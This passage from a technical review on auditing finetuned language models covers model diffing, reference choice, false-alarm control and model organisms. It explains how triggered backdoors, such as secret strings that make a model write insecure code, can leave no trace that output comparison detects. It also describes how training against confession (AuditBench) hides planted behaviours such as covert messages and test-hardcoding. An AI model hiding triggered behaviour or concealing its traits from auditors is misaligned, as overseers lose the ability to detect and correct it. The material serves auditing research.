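Vieira and colleagues find that all their models give non-standard tokenizations a non-negligible probability, whereas Hayase and colleagues leave them out and don't expect the choice between exact methods to make a significant difference in practice. An auditor should at least treat both models the same way. ByteSampler's conversion changes only how the end of a passage is scored, so it has little effect on the ranking of long passages. It is more useful for prefills and generating text.

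*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) describes a conversion that takes less compute because it uses only the predictions the model has already made for each token. It calculates the exact probability of the first byte by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that start with that byte. For later bytes, it keeps only the tokens that match the text so far. This is approximate because a shorter token followed by another one could spell the same text, and including that possibility would take another run of the model.

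Byte-level predictions make it possible to amplify the difference between two models with different tokenizers. Hayase and colleagues apply ByteSampler to proxy-tuning, a closely related technique that transfers one model's later training to another. Amplifying byte by byte can raise a word's probability much less than amplifying whole tokens does. Suppose finetuning raises the probability of "cake" from 0.1% to 2%, while other words starting with "c" total 5% in both models and none of them starts with "ca". The probability of "c" rises only from 5.1% to 7%, and the rest of the change appears at the "a". The log ratios of new to old probability at these two letters still add up to 3.0 nats, the same as for the whole word. But with an amplification weight of 1, "cake" has an 8.5% chance of appearing, compared with 29% when the program amplifies whole tokens, because the program rescales the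 probabilities to sum to 1 at each letter.

Byte probabilities would be of little use for Diff Mining, since a list of letters that finetuning made more likely is hard to interpret. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) describes a second conversion, from bytes to the other model's vocabulary. According to *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026), doing this directly means calculating 30,000 to 250,000 probabilities for every token of the text, and any errors in the byte probabilities compound. For Diff Mining's default of 30,000 contexts and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is 3.8 billion probabilities. Scoring only a few hundred chosen words would be feasible, but the auditor would find only words they had thought of.

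Converting both models to predict whole words would be more natural. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) describes such a conversion, but in its tests some models could not finish all the paragraphs at the algorithm's most precise settings.

### Matching tokens between models

A simpler approach is to compare only tokens that are spelled the same in both vocabularies, though there can be few of them. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) compared many models, and adding one with a non-Latin vocabulary of about 30,000 entries cut the number of strings they all shared from 3,471 to 152. An auditor comparing only two models should find more shared tokens.

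Two models can give a shared token different probabilities even when they predict the same text. Suppose both models give the next word a 2% chance of being "cake" and a 1% chance of being "cakes". If the first model's vocabulary has a token for "cakes" and the second model's has to split it into "cake" plus "s", the first model gives the token "cake" a probability of 2% and the second gives it 3%. That difference of 0.4 nats comes only from the tokenizers.

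Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, match stretches of text instead. Their program steps through both token sequences together. If one model has "1989" as a single token and the other has "198" and "9", the program extends the shorter stretch until both spell the same text. It then uses each model's activations at the last token of the stretch. On 1,000 samples of web and chat text, it aligned 99.2% with one pair of models and 99.1% with another. Most failures involved chat text with unusual characters such as curly quotation marks and emoji. After a failure, the program discards the rest of the sample.

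The same matching would work for log-likelihood ratios if you summed each model's log-probabilities within each stretch. Kocher and colleagues suggest that this matching, combined with a way to match vocabulary entries, could also extend Diff Mining to models with different tokenizers.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the matching to four models of about a billion parameters each, with different tokenizers. A single dictionary of features (recurring patterns in the activations), trained on all four models, explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate dictionaries did. This suggests that the matching is good enough to relate the internals of different models. The experiment doesn't test whether the method can find differences between models, because the training favours features they share.

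### Comparing models from different families

Jiralerspong and Bricken looked for differences between two models using a crosscoder, a network that learns one dictionary of features and reconstructs both models' activations from it. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, so the researchers reserved 5% of the 131,072 features for each model. A reserved feature can't help reconstruct the other model's activations.

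They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with a DeepSeek model. To check what a feature did, they added it to the model's activations or subtracted it, and read the answers:

| Model | Feature | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alignment with the Chinese government | Subtracting it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused |
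| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Adding it made the model assert that the United States is superior |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Adding it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich |

The researchers had expected political features because of earlier work, but the copyright feature surprised them, so it is better evidence that the method can find things nobody is looking for.

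These results were very noisy. Qwen had 5,129 reserved features that were active and interpretable, of which Claude flagged 251 as worth examining. Llama had 4,133, of which Claude flagged 351. Most of the flagged features concerned general subjects such as violence, sex and hacking, and many had a close equivalent among the other model's reserved features. The two models also refused requests on these subjects in similar ways. The features with the highest exclusivity scores included hiking trails in Llama and building materials in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive features don't reflect meaningful differences in behaviour, and recommend the method only for initial screening.

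The results also varied with the random starting point. Three runs with the same settings all found the Chinese government feature, but only two found a feature for American exceptionalism. Each run also found a separate feature for Taiwan or Hong Kong, but only one run found both.

The method takes far more compute than Diff Mining, which by default needs only 30,000 positions in ordinary text. Each crosscoder used 100 million pairs of activations. Collecting them took about 24 hours on three H100 GPUs, training took another 24 hours on one, and interpreting the features took about 500,000 requests to Claude.

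For auditing a finetune, the main limitation is that the comparison can't show when a model acquired a feature. The researchers found the Chinese government feature again in the DeepSeek model and call this a replication. But DeepSeek built that model from a Qwen3 8B base, so the feature may have come from the pretraining that both models share. Learning when the feature appeared would require comparing the models with their own earlier stages, but in preliminary tests, the researchers' version of the crosscoder had trouble comparing a base model with its finetune.

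### Estimating the cost of a poor reference

A badly chosen reference can be worse than none. In Koike and colleagues' tests, subtracting a smaller model's log-probability hurt detection far more than it helped. An audit is a different task, but a reference that had already learned what the auditor was looking for would harm it in the same way.

More often, a poor reference adds noise. Suppose the log ratios of unrelated passages are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 nat when the reference is the exact base and 5 nats when it is a model from another family. The sentence about cake has gained 6.7 nats. Of 100,000 unrelated passages, practically none would outrank it with the exact base, but about 9,000 would with the other model.

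If two references have independent errors, averaging their log-probabilities reduces the standard deviation from 5 nats to 3.5, and about 2,900 passages then outrank the sentence. The errors will rarely be fully independent, because both references lack anything peculiar to the base model. Anthropic's comparisons of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with both its predecessor and an earlier stage of its own training suggest also giving more weight to findings that appear with both references.

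Before starting, an auditor can use a model organism with a public base to estimate how much the missing base will lower the audit's score. They would audit the organism once with its exact base and once with a reference about as distant as the one available for the real audit, then take the difference between the two scores.

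## Choosing the test text and controlling false alarms

Even with a good reference model, an auditor can get a misleading result by scoring the wrong text. A passage's likelihood depends on its subject, language, date and genre as well as on whatever the auditor is looking for. A model trained mostly on older English web pages will assign low likelihood to a Vietnamese poem, a tweet or a report on last week's election, whoever wrote it. If such texts are more common in one of two groups, a test can tell the groups apart without measuring authorship, training or the effect of a finetune.

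### Where AI-text detectors go wrong

Binoculars corrects for difficulty only if its two Falcon models predict the kind of text being tested well. When Hans and colleagues tried it on Bulgarian, Urdu, Russian and Arabic, it rarely flagged human writing but missed much of ChatGPT's. They suspected Falcon was too weak in these languages and that a better pair of models would help.

A later test on Vietnamese supports this. In *VietBinoculars*, Nguyen and Akilesh (2025) replaced Falcon with a Vietnamese model and its chat version, and the AUROC on news and fiction rose from about 0.76 to over 0.99. They also had to lower the threshold from the 0.901 that Hans and colleagues had used. The best value for Vietnamese was 0.86 or 0.87, depending on the criterion. Flagging only 0.06% of human texts required a threshold of 0.70, at which the detector caught 48% of the AI-written articles in a validation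 set.

Text that models have memorised causes the opposite error. Hans and colleagues scored 11 famous texts, and three fell below the threshold for machine text. The table shows those three and three of the others:

| Text | Log-perplexity | Expected value | Score | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Yes |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | Yes |
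| Passage from the series *Cosmos* | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | Yes |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | No |
| First chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | No |
| Unreleased Bob Dylan song | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | No |

The Constitution is so common in training data that the models can reproduce it almost word for word. Fame alone isn't enough to cause a false alarm, though, since the Dickens chapter scored like other human text.

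Short posts are harder still. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested detectors on 12,000 posts about nine disasters. Binoculars did slightly worse than guessing with each of five pairs of models, with AUROCs from 0.417 to 0.492. With Falcon and the published threshold, it caught 1.8% of the AI posts and flagged 1.4% of the human ones. Resetting the threshold on posts about other disasters raised these figures only to 3.2% and 2.5%. With a pair of Qwen models, the threshold that best balanced missed AI posts against false alarms on those other disasters flagged 92% of the human posts in the test.

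Factors other than the genre could also be the cause. The AI posts came from a model finetuned to write realistic disaster posts, and another model had proofread half of the human posts.

### Dividing by compressed size

The zlib score, named after a compression program, divides a text's surprise by its compressed size. Of the 15 methods that Koike and colleagues compared, it ranked 10th for membership inference but 14th for detection, even though the two tasks share a best statistic in theory. Their explanation is that machine-written text is easier to compress than human text. The following invented figures show the effect for texts of equal length:

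| Text | Surprise (nats) | Compressed size (bytes) | Nats per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, not in the training data | 600 | 300 | 2.00 |
| Human, in the training data | 580 | 300 | 1.93 |
| Machine-written | 480 | 240 | 2.00 |

In membership inference, both groups usually consist of human text and compress equally well, so dividing surprise by compressed size preserves the small difference in surprise. In detection, the machine text is less surprising and also compresses better, so the two differences cancel.

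An auditor has little reason to use compressed size, because the base model already measures a passage's difficulty. Dividing a log-likelihood ratio by compressed size would also rank repetitive and machine-written passages higher, because they compress to fewer bytes. For example, a gain of 6 nats is 0.020 nats per byte for a passage that compresses to 300 bytes and 0.025 for one that compresses to 240.

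### Membership tests that detect something else

Many benchmarks for membership inference count texts from before a model's training cutoff as training data and later texts as unseen. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists several, including one that compares Stack Exchange posts from before 2017 with posts from after May 2023. A test can score well on such a benchmark by detecting when a text was written.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that simple classifiers could beat published attacks on several benchmarks without using the model. The classifiers relied on clues such as dates and small differences in how researchers had collected the texts from inside and outside the training data. Das, Zhang and Tramèr also warn that two collections can look alike on average and still differ in their most unusual texts. This matters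 in an audit because the top of a ranked list consists of unusual texts.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that these attacks barely beat guessing in most settings, and attributed earlier successes to differences, such as dates, between the texts the model had trained on and those it hadn't. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by choosing a fixed point in a single training run and comparing text used before it with text used after it. At that point the model has seen only the earlier text, but both groups come from the same source.

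Even careful controls can affect the result. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested whether a model's surprise could separate 12 famous lines from sentences absent from its training data. The AUROC was 0.83 when the absent sentences were the same lines with a word changed, and 0.94 when they were newly written modern prose. With so few lines, the gap could be due to chance. In a larger test, changing one word in a sentence from a novel raised the model's surprise by about 0.4 nats per token. The increase was about the same whether the original appeared in the training data once or a hundred times, so it probably occurred because the novelist's word fit better than the replacement.

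Machine-written controls can reverse the result. Naseh and Mireshghallah tested an attack on GPT-Neo that had an AUROC of 0.66 with human-written controls. When they replaced these controls with text from Llama 3.1, the AUROC fell to 0.20, so the attack usually rated the machine text as more likely to be training data than the real training data. With text from GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.39. The zlib score was the exception among the five attacks they tried, probably because machine text compresses well.

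### How a finetune moves whole kinds of text

The log-likelihood ratio between the finetuned model and its base removes some of these problems. Both models predict the Constitution easily, and both may predict a Vietnamese poem poorly, so neither text should rank high just because it is easy or hard to predict. But finetuning can change how well a model predicts a whole subject or genre.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the 50-billion-token final stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with 7,814 documents inserted. They chose each document by coin flip from a pair of documents from the same source with similar length and difficulty. The reference was the published model, which was trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions.

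A single reading of a scientific paper from arXiv raised its log-likelihood by 0.023 nats per token more than its partner's. But the partners, which the model had never read, had themselves gained 0.042. Unseen Wikipedia pages gained 0.011 and unseen Stack Exchange posts 0.007. About 90% of the inserted text came from arXiv, so training on some papers had apparently made all papers easier to predict. (Hardware differences between the two runs may have contributed.)

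An auditor who wants to know only the subject of a finetune can use this spillover, but it can hide a specific claim. Suppose a developer finetunes a model on ordinary medical articles and a few documents about an invented drug. Medical passages of a given length gain 10 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and a mention of the drug adds another 6 nats. If the gains are normally distributed, about 1,150 of 10,000 ordinary medical passages will rank above a typical passage about the drug. The auditor will correctly report that the finetuning was medical but may never see the drug.

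Format can have a similar effect. If finetuning taught a model to answer in bulleted lists, and each of 20 formatting tokens on a page gained 1 nat, those tokens add 20 nats to the page's score whatever its topic. The sentence about baking a cake at 450 °F gained only 6.7 nats. Leaving formatting tokens out of the sum helps, as does scoring the same content both as a list and as plain prose.

Finetuning on synthetic documents can make a model better at predicting AI prose in general, so AI-written passages about a suspected subject may score high even if the suspicion is wrong. To check for this, the auditor can have the same AI write passages on unrelated subjects and compare the two groups' scores. The comparison won't filter out quirks of the training data, such as the name Dr. Elena Rodriguez, which would still look like part of what the developer meant to teach.

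The test text can also lack the context that triggers the behavior. If a model praises a certain politician only in Polish conversations about taxes, English web pages may not reveal it. If one page in 100,000 has the right context, a random sample of 10,000 pages has about a 10% chance of including one. Auditors should therefore use several languages, genres and formats. Kocher and colleagues did this, and multilingual reasoning text revealed a bias about colors that they had missed with web pages. However, each additional collection of text adds another chance of a false alarm.

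### False alarms from searching

A search through 10,000 harmless passages produces about 100 false flags at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about one at 0.01%. If the collection also contains 20 relevant passages and the test catches half of them at the 1% rate, the auditor gets 10 real findings among about 110 flags.

When the effect is small, most flags can be wrong. In Banaei and colleagues' results, the log-likelihood ratio detected 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-positive rate. At those rates, if 0.2% of the documents in a collection had been in the training data, more than 99 out of 100 flags would be wrong.

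A threshold from a textbook distribution can be even worse. Banaei and colleagues divided each document's average log ratio by its estimated standard error. Under a standard normal distribution, 1% of unseen documents would have scored above 2.33, but 48% did. The standard error accounts for random variation between tokens but not for the spillover, which had raised the unseen documents' scores as well.

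Setting a separate threshold for each source, using unseen documents of the same kind, works better. When all sources shared one threshold, unseen arXiv papers largely determined it because they had gained most. Separate thresholds raised the share of inserted documents caught at a 1% false-positive rate from 3.8% to 16.5%. The share was 52% for Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% for full arXiv papers. These figures are rough because each threshold depended on a few high-scoring documents.

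An auditor who wants to name particular passages can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. Each of m passages gets a p-value, the chance that a harmless passage would score at least as high. The auditor sorts the p-values from the smallest up and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × q / m.

The first k passages are the findings. If certain assumptions about the harmless passages hold, at most a fraction q of the findings should be false on average.

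With 10,000 passages and q at 5%, a passage that stands out alone is flagged only if its p-value is 0.000005 or less. If the auditor estimates p-values by comparison with n harmless passages, the smallest possible value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching that threshold requires about 200,000 harmless passages. With 3,865, the number Banaei and colleagues used, the procedure would flag nothing unless at least 52 passages scored higher than all or nearly all of the harmless ones.

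In tests where half the candidates had been in the training data, a single search across all sources using the plain log ratio flagged no documents. Searching each source separately flagged 617 of the 4,832 inserted documents, along with 17 unseen ones. Also dividing the ratio by its standard error raised these counts to 1,265 and 36. When only 5% of the candidates were training documents, this last version flagged only five documents.

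Most audits don't need to prove anything about a single passage, so an auditor looking for ideas can tolerate false alarms and read 100 of them in an afternoon. The danger is treating the best-looking idea as a result, especially after trying many methods. An auditor who combines five collections of text, four statistics and three reference models gets 60 rankings. If each has an independent 1% chance of producing a false lead, there is a 45% chance that at least one will.

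### Held-out text and matched pairs

One remedy is to set aside part of the text before starting. The auditor searches the rest freely, writes down a specific hypothesis, such as "the model learned that cakes bake at 450 °F", and chooses a statistic. They then test that hypothesis on the part they set aside. This counts as a single test, no matter how many ideas they discarded during the search. Copies and near-copies of a page should be kept in the same part, or the test will partly reuse text the auditor has already searched.

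The held-out text also needs a suitable comparison. For the hypothesis about cakes, the auditor can write pairs of passages that are identical except for the temperature, and calculate

score = log F(450 version)/B(450 version) − log F(425 version)/B(425 version)

A general improvement on recipes raises the scores of both versions, so it largely cancels out in the difference between them. Subtracting the base model's scores also removes any preference it already had for one wording, the problem Nik Khah found with one-word changes.

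Matched pairs make small effects much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues could rarely identify a single inserted document, but 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the insertion at the 5% significance level. Adding more text wouldn't correct a poor match. Unseen arXiv papers gained 0.035 nats per token more than unseen Stack Exchange posts, and a comparison of the two would contain that error however many documents it used.

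Matching matters even more if the reference model comes from another family. Nik Khah compared OLMo 2 7B with Pythia 6.9B on 747 sentences from six novels, to test whether each model predicted a sentence better if its own training data contained more copies. The correlation was −0.94 across novels but only −0.08 among sentences from the same novel. The apparently strong effect across novels probably arose because the two families differ in how well they predict particular authors, whatever the number of copies.

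### Harmless finetunes as a control

To check what an audit would report if the finetuning had been harmless, the auditor can finetune the same base model on harmless data and repeat the whole procedure. Matched text can't show this. The harmless data should resemble the suspected data in amount, format and writing style, and the training settings should be as close as possible to those of the model being audited. If the word "professional" ranks high for both models, it probably reflects the style of the documents. If an AI agent describes the harmless model as deceptive, the auditor should discount similar descriptions of the model being audited.

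Some researchers use identical models instead. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) describes a crosscoder network designed to find features that finetuning changed. The method scores each feature from 0 to 1 by its relative contribution to reconstructing the two models' activations. A score of 0.5 means that the feature contributes equally to both, and a score near 0 or 1 means that it belongs almost entirely to one model. When the researchers ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the scores for features not designated as shared stayed between 0.492 and 0.506.

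That is a reasonable check for Delta-Crosscoder, because the network starts from random values and its training might have created differences that don't exist between the models. But the check is too easy for methods that compare outputs. Two identical models give the same logits for the same text, so every log-likelihood ratio is zero, apart from rounding errors, and there is nothing to rank. Any such method would pass, even one that produced hundreds of false alarms as soon as the models differed.

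Kassem and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0% across ten finetuned models, but they count a false positive when a method finds no feature that affects the finetuned behaviour, which is normally called a miss. In most of the models, only the highest-ranked of the three selected features had a consistent effect, so the other two were closer to false alarms in the usual sense.

Banaei and colleagues' measurements show how much the choice of control matters. The table gives the change in log-likelihood per token on documents that neither model had read:

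| Models compared | Average change (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs on the same data in a different order | 0.0001 | 0.0075 |
| Two runs with 0.135% of the training text replaced | 0.0243 | 0.0286 |

If both distributions were normal, a threshold that flagged 1% of documents in the first comparison would flag about 59% in the second. Two runs that differ only in data order are therefore also too easy a control. The harmless finetune has to include new text, preferably on the subject the auditor suspects. In the medical example, a control trained only on ordinary medical articles would remove much of the general gain and make the invented drug easier to see.

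One harmless finetune can expose common sources of noise, but it can't establish a small false-alarm rate. If the audited model scores higher than all n comparable harmless models, the auditor can claim a p-value no smaller than 1/(n + 1). Reaching 5% takes 19 harmless models, and 1% takes 99. Training that many may be practical for a model with a billion parameters but not for a large one. An auditor who can't train models can use other people's finetunes of the same base if there is good reason to think they are harmless.

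### Confirmation by ordinary prompting

A finding about probabilities becomes more useful if the finetuned model also shows the behaviour in normal use. The auditor should put ordinary questions to both models in their usual chat format, without amplification, and decide in advance what counts as the behaviour. The questions shouldn't suggest the answer. "How do I bake a sponge cake?" is a better test than "Should I bake it at 450 °F?", because a model may agree with the second. Whoever grades the answers shouldn't know which model wrote them.

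Ordinary prompting needs a correction for multiple tests too. Suppose the auditor asks each model 50 questions, and the finetuned model shows the behaviour six times while the base model never does. If the two models were equally likely to show it, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be 1.3%. That is convincing for one hypothesis chosen in advance. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm to 5% across ten hypotheses, the auditor has to test each one at 0.5%, and the finetuned model would have to show the behaviour at least eight times.

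## When finetuning leaves a weak trace

An audit can also miss what finetuning taught a model. Comparing two models' outputs on unrelated text works only if finetuning changed the predictions on that text, and some finetuning barely changes them.

### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

Suppose a finetuned model behaves exactly like its base unless the prompt contains a secret string, in which case it writes insecure code. If a share τ of the test contexts contain the string, the average KL divergence is

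average KL = τ × (KL with the trigger) + (1 − τ) × (KL without it)

Without the trigger, the KL between the two models is zero. If no test text contains the trigger, the average KL is also zero, however differently the models behave once triggered. Every log-likelihood ratio is then zero, so the ratios can't rank the texts and Diff Mining has no differences to count. Amplification doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero. It also can't make the finetuned model more likely to write the trigger, since both models give each token of the trigger the same probability until it is complete. If the trigger is six random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^30 possible combinations, which is too many to guess.

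Real finetunes usually leave a detectable trace. For example, the backdoor that made a model mention whales left a trace on ordinary web text. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues were able to train such traces away.

This limit doesn't apply to an auditor who has the weights, because two models that behave differently on even one input must have different weights. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* finds the strongest directions in the weight difference and checks how closely a model's activations align with them as it runs. It reports near-perfect detection of backdoor use. The method detects a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so it suits monitoring a deployed model better than auditing one beforehand.

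### How the Activation Difference Lens works

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averages the difference between two models' middle-layer activations over 10,000 unrelated web passages, so it looks for a change that finetuning made in every context. It does this separately for each of the first five token positions, which gives five vectors.

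Averaging reduces whatever varies from passage to passage. If each difference were a constant part plus independent noise ten times as large, averaging 10,000 of them would shrink the noise to a tenth of the constant part. Averaging would also hide a rare behaviour, because a change that occurs in one passage out of 10,000 adds only a ten-thousandth of its size to the average.

There are two ways to read the vectors. Patchscope inserts a vector into a prompt where each word is followed by an arrow and the same word again, so the model continues the pattern with whatever word the vector resembles. Steering adds the vector at every position while the finetuned model answers 20 ordinary prompts, using the greatest strength that leaves the text coherent. When the researchers steered the model with a preference for cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included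 "a cozy cat coffee".

They gave these results to an AI agent, GPT-5, which could also ask both models five questions. The agent identified at least the broad subject of the finetuning for 91% of the 33 model organisms and scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30%. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't have the results identified the broad subject for 39% and scored at least 4 on 1%.

The trace was so strong that the choice of reference model hardly mattered. For five sets of false facts on two kinds of model, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared the finetuned chat model with the pretrained-only model, even though that difference also includes all the ordinary chat training. Chat training on its own left little or no readable trace.

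### Why mixing in other data weakens the trace

The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time. To test this, they computed the average difference between the finetuned and base models' activations. They then ran the finetuned model with its activations along that direction replaced by the base model's. Its predictions on the finetuning documents got worse. On ordinary web text, predictions improved for two of the three models, which suggests that the constant signal had been harming them. For the third, Gemma 3 1B, they got slightly worse, but by about as much as when the researchers replaced activations along unrelated directions.

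If overfitting is the cause, a more varied training set should weaken the trace. To test this, the researchers added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts to the same 40,000 documents of false facts. Adding 4,000 made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of both, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. With twice as much ordinary text, steered answers were hardly more similar to the finetuning documents than unsteered answers were.

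Dilution can also weaken what the model learns. In a small Llama model, the trace disappeared at the lowest level of mixing, but the false beliefs were also weaker. They weakened less in the other two models. A faint trace may therefore mean that the model learned less. If an auditor fails on a diluted model organism, that counts against the method only if the model still shows the behaviour.

Diff Mining gets better results than ADL on diluted models. Kocher and colleagues attribute this to ADL needing a very prominent signal, while Diff Mining can use small changes among unlikely tokens.

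### Are model organisms too easy?

The ADL paper concludes that narrowly finetuned models are poor stand-ins for models that went through ordinary post-training, where the data is varied and serves many purposes. It recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour. The paper's experiments support the concern, since the method that easily revealed what narrow finetunes had learned found almost nothing in chat-tuned models.

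They still favour testing audit methods on model organisms, where the right answer is known, but only if the organisms become harder. Easy organisms can also expose a bad method, because a method that can't find 40,000 documents about cake is unlikely to find a few hundred hidden in a large training set. Some commercial finetunes are also fairly narrow. Vision-language models adapted to a particular field left fainter traces than the model organisms, but ADL could still partly detect them.

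Finetuning can also damage a model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reviewed 11 earlier projects and found that all measured the planted behaviour but none fully measured general chat ability. They propose also checking general knowledge, chat quality, whether a judge can tell the model's written reasoning from the base model's, and whether ADL reveals the planted behaviour.

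These checks were applied to 80 published models with a hidden rule for deciding, for example, whether to buy a car. The models' chat scores had fallen to 86% of the base model's, and their natural-reasoning scores to 47%. Retraining with direct preference optimization instead of imitation recovered much of the loss.

This kind of damage can dominate an audit that compares outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) examined a model finetuned on risky financial advice. Its answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original model, so an auditor would notice the shorter answers long before the bad advice.

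### Advice on building better organisms

Wang and colleagues recommend preference training over imitation and advise against mixing in chat data by default. Their evidence comes mainly from versions of Llama 3.1 8B that each had one of three medical biases, such as favouring low doses for Asian patients. Adding chat data made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the base model's in all six comparisons, partly because the models picked up the data's formatting.

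The two groups tested different kinds of training data, which explains the apparent contradiction with the ADL researchers' advice. The ADL experiments added ordinary web text to long documents on one subject, whereas Wang and colleagues added chat transcripts to short multiple-choice answers. ADL had detected almost nothing in the multiple-choice models even without mixing, so mixing had no readable trace to remove and only had side effects. A developer could check for a readable trace first and mix in other text only if there is one.

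Their third recommendation is to move the finished model's weights partway back towards the base model's:

merged weights = (1 − q) × base weights + q × finetuned weights

In one model with an age bias, biased answers were about as common at q = 0.8 as at q = 1. They became too rare for the researchers' purposes only at q = 0.6 or below. Moving towards the base model also restored most of the medical accuracy lost in finetuning.

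Merging may hide a finetune less well from someone who can see the logits than from someone who only reads the answers. For small changes, the logits move roughly in proportion to the weights, so q = 0.8 shrinks every logit difference by about a fifth. Diff Mining would produce nearly the same list, because it uses only the order of the differences in each context. With Contrastive Decoding Diffing, raising the amplification weight from 1 to 1.5 would make up for the shrinkage, since 0.8 × (1 + 1.5) = 1 + 1.

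More natural organisms aren't always harder to audit. Among 163 models with medical biases, the activations of those with the race bias revealed more about it when the model had kept more of its medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For the gender bias, activations revealed less in models with better chat quality (−0.40). These are only correlations, but they are a reason not to assume that a damaged organism is always easy to audit.

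### AuditBench and training against confession

The hidden behaviours in AuditBench's models are harder to find. Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, but others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when the context suggests it is writing training data.

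The four versions combine two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues taught the behaviour either with 40,000 documents describing it or with 3,000 chats showing it, plus 3,000 ordinary chats. An automated attacker then tried to extract confessions, and a language model rewrote the answers that confessed to remove the admission. Half the models learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half also learned to avoid the original confessions, through KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), and confessed less often.

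The investigating agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses named the behaviour. Its results varied enormously with how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average success across tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 51.3% |
| Chats | KTO | 22.2% |

The best tool, text completion with a helper model, succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easier group in the table and 82.6% on document-trained models with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on models trained on chats. It suits document-trained models because their finetuning trained them to continue text. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of 12 did worse than chat.

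Tools that use activations showed the same pattern. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group but made little difference on chat-trained models with imitation training. With KTO, they lowered success by nearly 4 points on both groups. Comparing models doesn't remove the gap either. Rank truncation, a comparison method from *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, also did much worse on chat-trained models.

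A tool can also fail because the agent misreads or ignores it. In two thirds of runs, agents given a plain text-completion tool never used it. In one case, activation features pointed to competitive programming problems, which was close to the model's actual behavior of hardcoding answers to pass tests. The agent still kept asking general questions about puzzles.

Triggered behaviour was sometimes easy to find with the right tool. Agents using ordinary chat rarely discovered that the model treated Anthropic researchers differently. Another tool made the model write the user's message instead of the reply, and the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. Agents with this tool found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the chat-trained version. Both versions had imitation training. The chat-trained result is surprising because that model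 was trained to predict only the assistant's messages. It had evidently learned something about the trigger anyway, so it was far from the limiting case.

Some of the original AuditBench models also learned unintentionally to write the user's next message after finishing an answer, because about 11% of the original KTO training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. Results from other studies that used the original models may not hold for the corrected ones.

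### A habit that a thousand prompts missed

An auditor who can't see the logits can ask both models the same questions and have a language model describe how the answers differ. Kempf and colleagues did this with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model listed the differences in each pair of answers, a program grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". A judge then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The researchers compared this method with one that has a third model read the answers and looks for differences in the features in its activations.

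Text comparison can find a behaviour even when it is uncommon. Both methods found the risky advice in the model trained on it. The judge found a difference in harmful advice on only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), and attributed it to the right model every time.

Neither method found the planted behaviour in a version of Gemma 2 9B that assumes the user is a woman. Both instead reported shorter answers, repetition and invented facts. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the model made the assumption when asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring it out. They collected 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models. Each model assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. At that rate, at most about four of each model's original 1,000 answers would show the assumption. A repeat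 with 513 more suitable prompts gave the same result.

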